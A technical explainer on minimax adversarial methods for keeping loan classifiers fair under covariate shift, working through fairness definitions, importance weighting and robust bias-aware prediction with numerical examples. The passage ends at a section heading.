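# Minimax adversarial learning of fair classifiers under distribution shift

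## Why a fair classifier can become unfair on a new population

A classifier is a rule, learned from past cases, that sorts new cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use classifiers in decisions about people, and a large research field studies how to keep the errors from falling mainly on one sex or one racial group. Most of its methods assume that the people a classifier is used on resemble the people in its training data. When they do not, a classifier that met a fairness requirement in training can violate it in use. Often nobody can tell, because nobody yet knows the true outcomes for the new people.

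Minimax adversarial learning is one response to this problem. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2021) train a classifier against an imagined adversary that fills in the missing outcomes in the most damaging way the known data allow.

### A lender whose applicants change

Suppose a lender trains a classifier on ten years of loans. For each past applicant, it has some features (income, debts, credit history), a group (1 or 0), and a true label, which is positive if the person repaid and negative if not. These past applicants are the source population, and next year's applicants are the target population. The lender sees the target applicants' features and groups when they apply, but it learns their labels only later, and some it never learns. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri) points out that lenders usually have some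 information about defaults among the customers who got credit and none about the customers they rejected.

The mix of loan applicants can change over time. *CredWise* (2026) compares loans from 2007–2016 with later ones using the population stability index, which is zero when a feature has the same distribution in both periods and grows as the distributions separate. For revolving credit use (roughly the share of their credit lines that borrowers have drawn), the index was 0.10 in 2017 and 0.33 in 2018, while for annual income it stayed at or below 0.01. Such drift shows that a classifier now faces a different mix of people, but doesn't prove that it has got worse. The drift may come from the wider economy, a change in who chooses to apply, or the lender's own decisions. *FairSense* (2025) describes a loop in which loan decisions feed back into credit scores, so that one group's scores fall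 and a system that was fair at launch becomes unfair.

### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose 100 people apply from each group. In group 1, 60 of them would repay; in group 0, 30 would.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups, whatever the true labels. A lender could achieve it by screening group 1 with care and approving half of group 0 at random:

| Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | All approved |
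|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 50 of 100 |
| 0 | 15 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 50 of 100 |

The approval rates match, yet a reliable applicant from group 0 has a much worse chance of approval than a reliable applicant from group 1. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise this objection and also object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. Here, a classifier that approved exactly the people who would repay would break parity, because it would approve 60 people from one group and 30 from the other.

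They proposed two definitions that depend on the true label. Equalized opportunity requires equal true positive rates, the true positive rate being the share of truly positive people who receive a positive decision:

| Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 52 of 100 |
| 0 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 45 of 100 |

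Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well, so the lender must also approve the same share of defaulters in each group:

| Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 56 of 100 |
| 0 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 38 of 100 |

A perfect classifier satisfies both definitions, but checking them requires labels. A lender can check demographic parity on next year's applicants by counting approvals, but it cannot compute a true positive rate without knowing who would have repaid. Rezaei and colleagues focus on equalized opportunity, so the relevant quantity is the fairness gap D, the true positive rate of group 1 minus that of group 0.

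### What covariate shift does to the gap

Under covariate shift the mix of people changes, in features and in group, while the probability of each label given features and group stays as it was. With x for the features, a for the group and y for the label, the two populations are

P_src(x, a, y) = P_src(x, a) · P(y | x, a)

P_trg(x, a, y) = P_trg(x, a) · P(y | x, a)

and the last factor is the same in both lines. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of two areas, one with fewer female loan applicants than the other: the mix differs, but a woman with given finances is equally likely to repay in either. (Usage varies. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, keep the name for a change in the features and call a change in the groups' shares demographic shift.)

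In label shift, the share of repayers changes, but repayers and defaulters in each group keep their old distributions of features. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that a fixed classifier then keeps exactly the same true and false positive rates. In concept shift, the probability of repayment changes for applicants with the same features. For example, a recession can make the same applicant less likely to repay, so the old labels become a poor guide to the new ones.

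Covariate shift offers no such protection for the true positive rate, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to see it. Let the lender use a single feature, whether an applicant's income is steady or irregular. People with steady incomes repay with probability 0.8 and people with irregular incomes with probability 0.4, in both groups and in both populations. The lender approves everyone with a steady income and nobody else. Between source and target only one thing changes, which is that fewer applicants from group 0 have steady incomes:

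| Population | Steady | Irregular | Expected repayers | Repayers approved | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, group 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 40 | 2/3 |
| Source, group 0 | 50 | 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 40 | 2/3 |
| Target, group 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 40 | 2/3 |
| Target, group 0 | 20 | 80 | 16 + 32 = 48 | 16 | 1/3 |

The fairness gap goes from zero to one third. No kind of applicant became more or less likely to repay, and the lender decides every case as before. The gap moves because a true positive rate is an average over repayers,

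TPR(a) = Σ P(x | a) P(y=1 | x, a) p(x, a) / Σ P(x | a) P(y=1 | x, a),

where p(x, a) is the probability of approval and the sums run over all values of x. Covariate shift leaves the second and third factors alone and changes the first. In the source, a third of group 0's repayers had irregular incomes; in the target, two thirds do, and the lender turns all of them away.

One can fairly object that this lender did nothing wrong, because it applied one standard to everybody. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls the general problem infra-marginality: when groups differ in their distributions of risk, a single threshold produces different error rates, and those rates reflect the shapes of the distributions more than the quality of the decisions. Hardt and colleagues consider the applicant who would repay but is rejected because the lender's features are too coarse. That applicant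 bears the burden of the lender's ignorance. Equalized opportunity shifts the burden to the lender, which then has a reason to find features that identify the reliable people among those with irregular incomes. Arithmetic does not settle this dispute, but it does show that a lender who has promised equal true positive rates can break the promise without changing anything it does.

### An illustration from German credit data

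Rezaei and colleagues produced the effect with the German credit data, a benchmark of 1,000 real loan records with 20 features, and compared two groups by gender. To create a shift, they computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of features along which the applicants differ most. They then drew 400 records as the source, favouring one region of that component, and 400 of the remaining records as the target, favouring values near the overall average. The draws depended on features and group but not on labels, so the shift is a covariate shift. The source and target means on the component were 0.07 apart in the mildest of three versions and 1.24 and 1.81 apart in the others, with standard deviations within the samples between about 0.5 and 1.

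The experiments included two methods that equalize true positive rates on the source and ignore the shift. One is the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a finished classifier's decisions separately for each group. The other adds the fairness requirement while training a logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. For both methods, the gap in true positive rates between groups on the target generally grew as the shift grew. The axis of the published chart ends at 0.08, or eight percentage points, so the gap was not enormous.

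However, an applicant's sex can't be recovered from these records, because single men and women who are not single share one code, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same loans. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that many fairness papers extracted sex from that column anyway. The loans also date from 1973 to 1975, and the sample contains a far higher proportion of bad credits than the bank had. The illustration still holds for two groups defined by a recorded column, which is enough to make a point about methods, but it is not evidence about women and men.

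### Reweighting the old data, and where it breaks down

An obvious repair is to make the old data look like the new. It starts from the loss that training minimizes. In this line of work that is the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If the classifier gave an applicant who repays a 0.9 chance of repaying, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, at 0.01 it is 4.6, and at 0, where the classifier is certain and wrong, it is infinite. For applicants who repay with probability 0.8, the average loss is smallest when the classifier gives exactly 0.8, so minimizing log loss favours accurate probabilities over more extreme ones.

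Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the source, but the lender cares about the loss over the target. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each source record's loss by 1/r, the target density divided by the source density at that point. In the example above, steady incomes in group 0 fell from 50 to 20, so those records get a weight of 0.4, and records with irregular incomes get 1.6. The weighted number of repayers is 0.4 × 40 + 1.6 × 20 = 48, of whom the lender approves 16. This gives a true positive rate of one third, the same as in the target, without using any target labels. With unlimited data, the method is exact as long as every kind of person in the target also occurs in the source.

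With limited data, the weights can be very uneven. Liu and Ziebart write in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* that a few heavily weighted records then dominate the average, that these records vary greatly from one sample to the next, and that the resulting classifier is often far too confident on the target.

How bad this gets depends on the distance between the populations. Let one feature follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in both, with the same variance and with means d standard deviations apart. Measured in standard deviations from the source mean, the weight at x is exp(dx − d²/2). It has no upper limit, since it keeps growing as x moves out on the target's side. Its average over the source is 1, and the average of its square is

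E_src[exp(2dx − d²)] = exp(2d² − d²) = exp(d²).

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give a general formula that reduces to this one when the variances are equal. They also recall the rule of thumb that N weighted records have an effective sample size of about N divided by this mean square.

| d | Mean square of the weights | What 10,000 records are worth |
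|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | about 3,700 |
| 2 | 55 | about 180 |
| 3 | 8,100 | about 1 |

Small shifts in many independent features add up because their squared distances sum. Twenty features that each move by half a standard deviation give d² = 5 and a mean square of about 148. The German samples are a milder case. Treating the principal component as Gaussian and putting the reported means and standard deviations into Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula gives a mean square of about 1.02 for the mildest shift and between 15 and 16 for the other two. For those two shifts, 400 source records have an effective sample size of roughly 25.

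The mean square is a somewhat pessimistic measure because very rare records contribute much of it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions a sample size of about the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, is necessary and sufficient. For these Gaussians that is exp(d²/2), or about 1.6, 7.4 and 90 for d of 1, 2 and 3. This still grows exponentially in d², but with half the exponent.

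Rezaei and colleagues make a stronger complaint about importance weighting, and it is wrong as stated. They write that its error has a guaranteed bound on finite data only if the average of the weights over the target is finite, and that two Gaussians with equal variance and slightly different means already fail this condition. But the average weight over the target equals the average squared weight over the source, which the calculation above shows is exp(d²), and this is finite for every d. For means a tenth of a standard deviation apart it is 1.01, compared with 1 for no shift. Cortes and colleagues, whom the 2021 paper cites for the condition, analyze this case. The weights have no maximum, so their simplest bound is uninformative, but a further theorem needs only a finite mean square, and its error term shrinks with the number of records m as m^(−3/8) instead of m^(−1/2). For Gaussians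 of a single feature, the condition fails only when the target variance is at least twice the source variance. Liu and Ziebart, who stated the same condition in 2014, illustrated it with targets that have fatter tails than the source, where the condition can fail.

So reweighting between Gaussians of equal variance has a guarantee, and it works well when the shift is slight. At a shift of three standard deviations, the guarantee still holds but is almost useless to a lender with ten thousand records. The case for a different method therefore depends on large shifts, or on targets much more spread out than the source.

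### Choosing for the worst case

A minimax method selects the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss, rather than estimating the target loss from a few heavily weighted records. The worst case is taken over all admissible label distributions, which are the many assignments of repayment probabilities to the new applicants that agree with everything the lender has chosen to hold fixed from its data. If classifier A would have a loss of 0.2 under one admissible distribution and 0.9 under another, and classifier B would have 0.5 and 0.6, the method selects B, even though A might have turned out better. Liu and Ziebart built a classifier on this principle for log loss alone. Rezaei and colleagues added a penalty for the fairness gap, also computed from the labels that the adversary chooses.

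## The adversary that chooses the labels of the target population

The classifier of Liu and Ziebart comes out of a game between two players, a predictor P and an adversary Q. Neither player can change who is in the target population, because the unlabelled data fix that. The adversary chooses only labels: for every kind of applicant x, it sets a probability q(x) that such a person would repay. (Fairness plays no part in this game, so x here includes the group.) The predictor sets its own probability p(x) and pays the average log loss over the target,

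L(p, q) = E_trg[−q(x) log p(x) − (1 − q(x)) log(1 − p(x))].

The predictor tries to make L small and the adversary tries to make it large.

### Feature matching

If the adversary could choose any labels at all, it would contradict every prediction, and the predictor could do no better than give everyone 0.5. Feature matching ties the adversary to the old data. The lender picks a list of features φ(x), such as the constant 1, income and debts, multiplies each by the label, and averages the products over the source. An admissible label distribution must reproduce these averages, c:

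E_src[q(x) φ(x)] = E_src[y φ(x)] = c.

The constant feature requires the adversary to match the share of repayers in the source, and the income feature requires it to match their average income. Rezaei and colleagues describe simple features like these as the typical choice, but a lender can add squares and products of features. The method relies on covariate shift to use the same function q in both the constraint, which averages over the source, and the loss, which averages over the target.

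In group 0 from the earlier example, 50 of the 100 source applicants had steady incomes, 50 had irregular ones, and 60 repaid. In the target, the split between steady and irregular incomes is 20 to 80. If the lender matches only the overall share of repayers, the adversary may choose any two repayment probabilities, one for each income type, that add up to 1.2. The true pair (0.8 for steady incomes, 0.4 for irregular ones) meets this condition, but so do 0.6 and 0.6, or 0.2 and 1. If the lender also matches the share of people who had a steady income and repaid, the adversary can choose only the true pair.

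### Why both players choose the same distribution

Suppose the adversary had to announce q first. The predictor's best reply would be p = q, since average log loss is smallest at the true probabilities. The loss would then equal the entropy of q over the target,

H_trg(q) = E_trg[−q(x) log q(x) − (1 − q(x)) log(1 − q(x))],

which is 0 when every label is certain and 0.693 when every probability is 0.5. So an adversary who moves first picks the admissible q with the greatest target entropy. To find it, attach a multiplier θ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero:

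P_trg(x) log[(1 − q(x)) / q(x)] + P_src(x) θ·φ(x) = 0.

Dividing by P_trg(x) brings in the density ratio r(x) = P_src(x) / P_trg(x). With s(x) = θ·φ(x) for the score, the solution is

q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(x) s(x))).

This is logistic regression with the score multiplied by r, and θ is chosen so that q meets the constraint. In the lender's example, r is 50/20 = 2.5 for steady incomes and 50/80 = 0.625 for irregular ones. If only the overall share is matched, θ is 0.263, and the probabilities are 0.66 for steady incomes and 0.54 for irregular ones.

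In the actual game, the predictor commits first, but it does no worse than if it moved second. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, proved this for a game in which an observer chooses a code, nature chooses a distribution, and the observer's loss is the average length of the code words. An ideal code gives an outcome of probability p a word of length −log p, so this loss is a log loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, extended the theory to other losses and gave a short proof for constraints on averages.

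Their proof also applies here. Let p* be the distribution of greatest entropy and H* its entropy. A calculation after the discussion of the density ratio shows that p* has loss H* against every admissible q. Any other p has a loss of at least H* when the adversary plays p*, because the best reply to p* is p* itself. So no p has a lower worst-case loss than p*, and both players choose p* at equilibrium.

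Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether a lender should be this cautious, and they warn that minimax methods have problems of their own.

### How the density ratio sets the confidence

For an applicant with a score of 2, the probability depends on r as follows:

| r | r × score | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

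Confidence falls where source data are scarce because the adversary must match averages over source applicants while maximizing entropy averaged over target applicants. Matching the source averages requires making some labels fairly certain, which lowers the target entropy. The entropy falls least if the adversary makes labels certain where source applicants are many and target applicants few. Where r is 0.1, target applicants are relatively ten times as common as source applicants. Changing the labels there barely affects the source averages but changes the target loss considerably, so the adversary leaves those labels close to even.

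Where the source has nobody, r is zero and the predictor gives 0.5 regardless of the score. Unlike importance weighting, this method therefore does not need the source to cover the whole target. Ordinary logistic regression and importance weighting extend their fitted line into the empty region and often make confident predictions there.

Since r is never negative, it can't move a probability across 0.5. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023) point out in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* that, for a fixed θ, r affects only the confidence of a prediction, not the predicted class. This is less useful to a lender with a cut-off of 0.7, who would approve the second applicant in the table and reject the fourth. The fitted θ also depends on the ratios, so the scores generally differ from those of ordinary logistic regression.

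### A loss the lender can compute without target labels

For this predictor, −log(1 − p) equals log(1 + exp(rs)), and −log p equals the same thing minus rs. Its loss against any q is therefore

L(p*, q) = E_trg[log(1 + exp(r(x) s(x)))] − E_trg[q(x) r(x) s(x)].

Only the second term involves q. Weighting a target average by r turns it into a source average, provided that every kind of person in the source also occurs in the target. The second term then becomes θ·E_src[q(x) φ(x)], which equals θ·c for every admissible q, so the loss is the same for every admissible q. That loss is H*, because p* is admissible and its loss against itself is its entropy.

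The lender's example, with only the overall share matched, shows what this buys. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that knows the true source probabilities and simply uses them:

| Labels in the target | Steady | Irregular | Loss of the minimax predictor (0.66, 0.54) | Loss of a predictor that gives 0.8 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true pair | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.680 | 0.638 |
| No difference | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.680 | 0.759 |
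| Reversed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.999 |

Using the minimax predictor adds 0.04 to the log loss if the first row is true and reduces it by far more if the third is. But a log loss of 0.680 is hardly better than the 0.693 of a coin flip, and the guarantee covers only the average loss. The predictor assigns people with irregular incomes a repayment probability of 0.54 when the true value is 0.4, and it predicts about 56 repayers per hundred target applicants when there are 48.

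Under covariate shift, the true repayment probabilities satisfy the adversary's constraints if c is exact, because they produced the source averages. A lender could then know its average log loss on next year's applicants before any of them had repaid. *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015) uses this property to decide which records are worth paying someone to label. If the predictor's entropy bounds its loss, labels that reduce its uncertainty also reduce that bound.

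With a finite sample, c contains sampling error, so the true averages usually differ from it slightly. Liu and colleagues therefore let the adversary deviate from c by a small margin. If the margin is wide enough to contain the sampling error with probability 1 − α, then with at least that probability the true loss is no greater than the predictor's entropy, so the equality becomes an upper bound. Errors in the estimated densities do more harm than sampling error. If the target density is wrong, the guarantee doesn't apply to the real target population. If the estimated source density is too spread out, the bound is unlikely to hold, and if it fits the source records too closely, the predictor is needlessly conservative.

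If the truth is not admissible, because repayment probabilities changed or because c is off, the same algebra gives the size of the error:

true loss − H* = θ·(c − E_src[q_true(x) φ(x)]).

This can be positive or negative. Suppose a recession lowers both repayment probabilities by ten points, to 0.7 and 0.3. The true labels would then give a source share of 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the loss would rise by 0.263 × 0.1, from 0.680 to 0.706. This is higher than the loss from a coin flip, and the lender could not detect the change from the unlabelled data.

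Importance weighting requires every kind of applicant in the target to occur in the source, and this method requires the reverse. Suppose nobody with a steady income applies any more. The adversary can then set the steady-income probability to 0.7 without reducing the target loss, since no target applicant has a steady income, and satisfy the constraint with a probability of 0.5 for everybody else. The source data no longer restrict the target labels in any useful way. The entropy still bounds the loss, but the bound is no better than for a coin flip. Segovia-Martín and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem, in which r is very large at some target points and the predictor is confident only there.

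### The experiments of 2014

Liu and Ziebart tested the predictor on four classification tasks from the UCI repository: telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, judging whether a car is acceptable, recognizing a win for X in tic-tac-toe, and deciding nursery-school recommendations. They drew source samples that favoured randomly chosen parts of each dataset, drew target samples without bias, and averaged over 50 such pairs. The features were the inputs and their squares. They measured log loss in base 2, so a coin flip scores 1. The figures below come from the reply to reviewers that NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, published with the reviews:

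| Method | Mushroom | Car | Tic-tac-toe | Nursery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax predictor | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Importance weighting | 2.98 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 3.90 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 0.40 |

One reviewer objected that the method was usually only slightly better than a uniform guess, and asked whether the artificial shifts had made the tasks too hard. Liu and Ziebart replied that beating a uniform guess was difficult here, given how the other methods had done, and that real systems need predictors that can say "I don't know". They had also given the competing methods the most favourable regularization (the penalty that keeps θ small), which a user could not have chosen without target labels.

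Assigning everyone a probability of 0.63 when 63 percent are positive also gives a loss of 0.95, so the predictor had learned very little on the mushroom and tic-tac-toe data. It beat the other methods there because they were confidently wrong. On the nursery data, the patterns in the source did carry over to the target, and caution raised log loss by about half.

### Too much caution when there are many features

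Liu and Ziebart later raised the main objection to their own predictor. In *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), they write that it can be too conservative, making nearly uniform predictions wherever source data are lacking, and that this gets worse as the number of features grows.

In the earlier Gaussian example, the predictor gives probabilities close to 0.5 for half the target applicants, even though no single feature moves much. The median value of r among target applicants is exp(−d²/2), which is 0.08 when the twenty features each move by half a standard deviation. An applicant with that ratio and a score of 2 gets a probability of 0.54, and would need a score of about 24 to reach 0.88.

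One response is to constrain the adversary more tightly. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, argue that with too few features the adversary can match the source averages by making labels certain where target applicants are rare and leaving them uncertain across the rest of the target. In a two-dimensional illustration, expanding the plain features to include all powers and products up to third order cut the target log loss from 0.74 to 0.53 and the entropy from 0.93 to 0.73. The extra features helped by restricting the adversary's choices rather than by fitting a curve, since the true boundary between the classes was a straight line.

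To get many features cheaply, Liu and colleagues use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two records and stands in for a very long, even infinite, list of features. They prove that with a rich enough kernel the target loss converges to the best possible as data accumulate, provided that the ratios are exact and both densities are positive everywhere. At realistic sample sizes the gain was uneven. On handwritten digits with noise added to the target images, the loss fell from 0.55 to 0.42 for telling 7 from 9, and from 0.48 to 0.39 for 3 and 8. On a four-class vehicle task with 200 source records it fell from 1.94 to 1.92, where a uniform guess scores 2. On a three-class task about the age of abalone it went from 1.59 to 1.58, which is the score of a uniform guess. Importance weighting with the same kernel scored 88 on the vehicles, so caution was still much the better policy,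 but kernels did little to reduce it. They leave r as it is, and regularization works against the huge scores that a small r calls for. (*Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (2020) takes the approach to neural networks and trains the estimator of r together with the classifier.)

The other reply changes the population on which the averages must match. In Liu and Ziebart's 2017 version, the modeller picks a generalization distribution P_gen, reweights the source averages to it, and requires the adversary to match those. The score's multiplier becomes P_gen(x) / P_trg(x). If P_gen is the source distribution, this is the 2014 predictor. If P_gen is the target distribution, the multiplier is 1 everywhere and the method is importance-weighted logistic regression, as the 2014 paper had already proved. In the lender's example with only the overall share matched, setting P_gen to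 the target distribution gives everyone 0.48. That is the correct average for the target, but the loss is 0.692, slightly worse than the cautious predictor's 0.680. Once the lender also matches the steady-income feature, both choices of P_gen give 0.8 and 0.4, because the choice matters only to the extent that the matched features leave the labels undetermined.

Between the extremes, the modeller can treat features separately. For a feature that has shifted little, the multiplier can be that feature's own density ratio instead of the joint ratio for all features. In the Gaussian example, each feature's own ratio at the target mean is 0.88, while the joint ratio is 0.08. With a multiplier of 0.88, a score of 2 gives a probability of 0.85.

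Liu and Ziebart present this as an assumption about which features generalize. Under covariate shift with exact ratios, though, the reweighted averages are correct for any P_gen that the source covers, so with unlimited data the modeller assumes nothing extra. With limited data, the reweighting adds sampling error, because to use one feature's own ratio, the modeller must reweight the source for the shift in the other nineteen. In the Gaussian example those weights have a mean square of exp(4.75), or about 116, which reduces 10,000 records to an effective sample size of about 86, only slightly more than the 67 or so left by full importance weighting.

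Using separate features still helped in the experiments. On documents in six categories, with one of two languages changed between source and target, a uniform guess scores 2.58. The 2014 predictor scored between 2.38 and 2.54, the version with separate features between 1.69 and 1.96, and importance weighting between 6.2 and 10.4. On a spam-filtering task in the same paper, the 2014 predictor scored 1.80, although a coin flip scores 1 and the predictor's entropy can never exceed 1. The conditions of the theorem evidently did not hold with 100 source records and estimated ratios, so its guarantee did not apply.

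Segovia-Martín and colleagues later limited both kinds of weight with a cap, C. They give each source record the weight min(1/r, C) and multiply each target score by min(C·r, 1). With C = 5 and a score of 2, the applicants in the earlier table with r of 3, 1 and 0.5 would all get 0.88, and the one with r of 0.1 would get 0.73. A large C gives importance weighting. They choose C by comparing the worst-case losses computed in training, which requires no target labels.

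Their comparison used classification error, not log loss, and on that measure the 2014 predictor did not clearly beat importance weighting. Its error was lower in 11 of 21 tasks, higher in 8 and equal in 2. The log-loss version of double weighting never had a higher error than the 2014 predictor. The largest gains were on newsgroup posts, where the source and target posts come from different periods. Errors there fell from 0.40–0.42 to 0.11–0.22. Most of that improvement seems to come from weighting both source and target records, since the related method that weights only the source records had errors of 0.34–0.41.

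## Adding fairness when source and target are the same

Liu and Ziebart's game limits the lender's average loss but does not limit how unevenly the errors are split between the two groups. Rezaei, Fathony and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification*, added fairness in the simpler setting without a shift, where the density ratio is 1 everywhere. The adversary still chooses labels by feature matching, but the predictor may now choose only classifiers that are fair on the training data.

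### Why the players no longer agree

All three fairness definitions require the groups to have the same average p, taken over everyone, over repayers, or over repayers and defaulters separately. The lender knows who repaid, so each average is a sum of the predictor's probabilities with fixed weights. Each requirement is therefore linear in p.

Without fairness, both players choose the same distribution because the predictor's best reply to q is p = q. Fairness can rule out that reply. In the earlier example, the two groups have repayment rates of 0.6 and 0.3. If group membership is among the features, the adversary's labels must match those rates, while demographic parity requires the predictor's average to be the same in both groups, so no fair p can equal an admissible q. Memarrast (2023) points out in *Distributionally-Robust and Specification-Robust Fairness for Machine Learning* that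 the game then no longer reduces to maximizing entropy.

To find the new equilibrium, attach a multiplier λ to the fairness equation. Let f₁ and f₀ be the groups' shares of the training data, and suppose group 1 has the higher average, so that λ is positive. For an applicant from group 1, the predictor minimizes

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + (λ/f₁) p.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = p + (λ/f₁) p(1 − p).

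In group 0 the last term of the loss is −(λ/f₀) p, which gives q = p − (λ/f₀) p(1 − p). The adversary's probabilities are therefore higher than the predictor's in group 1 and lower in group 0.

The adversary's payoff is linear in q. With s for the applicant's score, each unit of q adds s − log[p/(1 − p)], so the adversary chooses a q strictly between 0 and 1 only if this is zero. That happens when p equals the logistic probability e = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). If q would have to exceed 1, the adversary stops at 1, and the predictor's best reply is p = f₁/λ. The same reasoning at q = 0 gives a floor for group 0:

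group 1: p = min{e, f₁/λ}

group 0: p = max{e, 1 − f₀/λ}

This is logistic regression with a cap on one group's probabilities and a floor under the other's. If λ is negative, the cap and the floor switch groups.

### A case with a cap of 0.5

Let λ/f₁ be 2. Then q = 3p − 2p² in group 1, which is 0.625 at p = 0.25 and reaches 1 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.6 it would be 1.08, which is impossible, so the predictor's probability stops at 0.5. If four of ten applicants belong to group 1, λ is 0.8 and the floor for group 0 is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25:

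| Group | Logistic probabilities e | Predictor's p | Adversary's q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 1, 1, 0.88, 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.45, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.45, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.42, 0.17, 0.12, 0, 0, 0 |

The predictor's average is 0.40 in both groups, while the adversary's is 0.85 in group 1 and 0.12 in group 0. Since the adversary has to match each group's repayment rate, training would produce these scores only if 85% of group 1 and 12% of group 0 had repaid. The correction is large because these rates are so far apart, and it also affects applicants below the cap. For example, an applicant in group 1 with a 0.52 chance of repaying under the adversary has a 0.2 chance of approval.

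The equation makes approval rates equal if the lender approves each applicant at random with probability p. A lender who instead approves everyone with p above 0.5 would approve one of the six applicants in group 0 and nobody in group 1. The fairness equation therefore relies on random decisions, even though Rezaei and colleagues criticize Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method for flipping some decisions at random. They also point out that their own adjustment never reverses the order of scores within a group.

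The predictor's log loss is also no longer the same against every admissible q. Where a cap or floor applies, the loss depends on q and is greatest at the adversary's choice. If the true labels are admissible, the value of the game is now only an upper bound on the true loss.

### Finding the thresholds by sorting

For any given scores, one number λ sets both thresholds. The algorithm sorts group 1's logistic probabilities from the top and group 0's from the bottom. At each step it could lower the cap to the next probability in group 1 or raise the floor to the next one in group 0. Either move implies a new λ and so also moves the other threshold. The algorithm takes whichever move closes less of the difference between the averages, and stops once the difference has closed or reversed. In the example, these are the steps that move the averages or start the floor:

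| Cap, group 1 | Floor, group 0 | Average, group 1 | Average, group 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.550 | 0.333 | 0.217 |
| 0.70 | none | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.342 | 0.108 |
| 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.350 | 0.475 | −0.125 |

The last step overshoots. The difference changes linearly with the cap between the last two rows, so the algorithm can solve for the exact answer, a cap of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. Sorting the n records takes most of the running time, which grows as n log n. The order changes little between training rounds, so sorting methods suited to nearly sorted lists can make the running time grow almost in proportion to n.

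### Why the remaining problem is convex

With λ found this way, training only has to choose the weights θ. For a fixed λ, each record contributes a function of its score with slope q − y. As the score rises, q rises or stays at its limit, so the slope never falls and the function is convex. Scores are linear in θ, so the sum over records is also convex in θ. The right λ for each θ maximizes this sum, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Training therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a penalty on large weights makes the solution unique.

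The gradient formula in the paper's supplement mistakenly gives the slope as p − y instead of q − y for records that no cap or floor affects, ignoring that the thresholds move when the scores do. If the weights were trained with that formula, the adversary's labels would generally violate feature matching. Rezaei and colleagues' 2021 algorithm for the shifted case uses q here.

### Predicting when the rule depends on the true label

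Under demographic parity, a lender can apply the cap and floor directly to new applicants. Under equalized opportunity, they apply only to people who will repay, so each applicant has two probabilities of approval, one as a repayer and one as a defaulter. In training, the lender knows which to use because it knows who repaid. For a new applicant, it has to average the two, weighted by the applicant's probability of repaying, w.

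The method takes w from the adversary. Let u be the adversary's q for a repayer with these features, and v its q for a defaulter. For consistency, w must equal wu + (1 − w)v, which gives

w = v / (1 − u + v).

Suppose the floor for group 0's repayers is 0.25 and a new applicant's logistic probability is 0.1. The classifier would approve this applicant with probability 0.25 if they were a repayer and 0.1 if they were a defaulter. Since u is 0 and v is 0.1, w is 0.09 and the overall chance of approval is 0.114.

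That average undoes part of the correction. Such a repayer counted as 0.25 in the fairness equation during training, but the same person gets 0.114 in use. In group 1, u is 1 wherever the cap applies, so w is also 1 and the cap applies in full. Group 0's true positive rate can therefore fall below group 1's even on the training data.

### What the method finds with unlimited data

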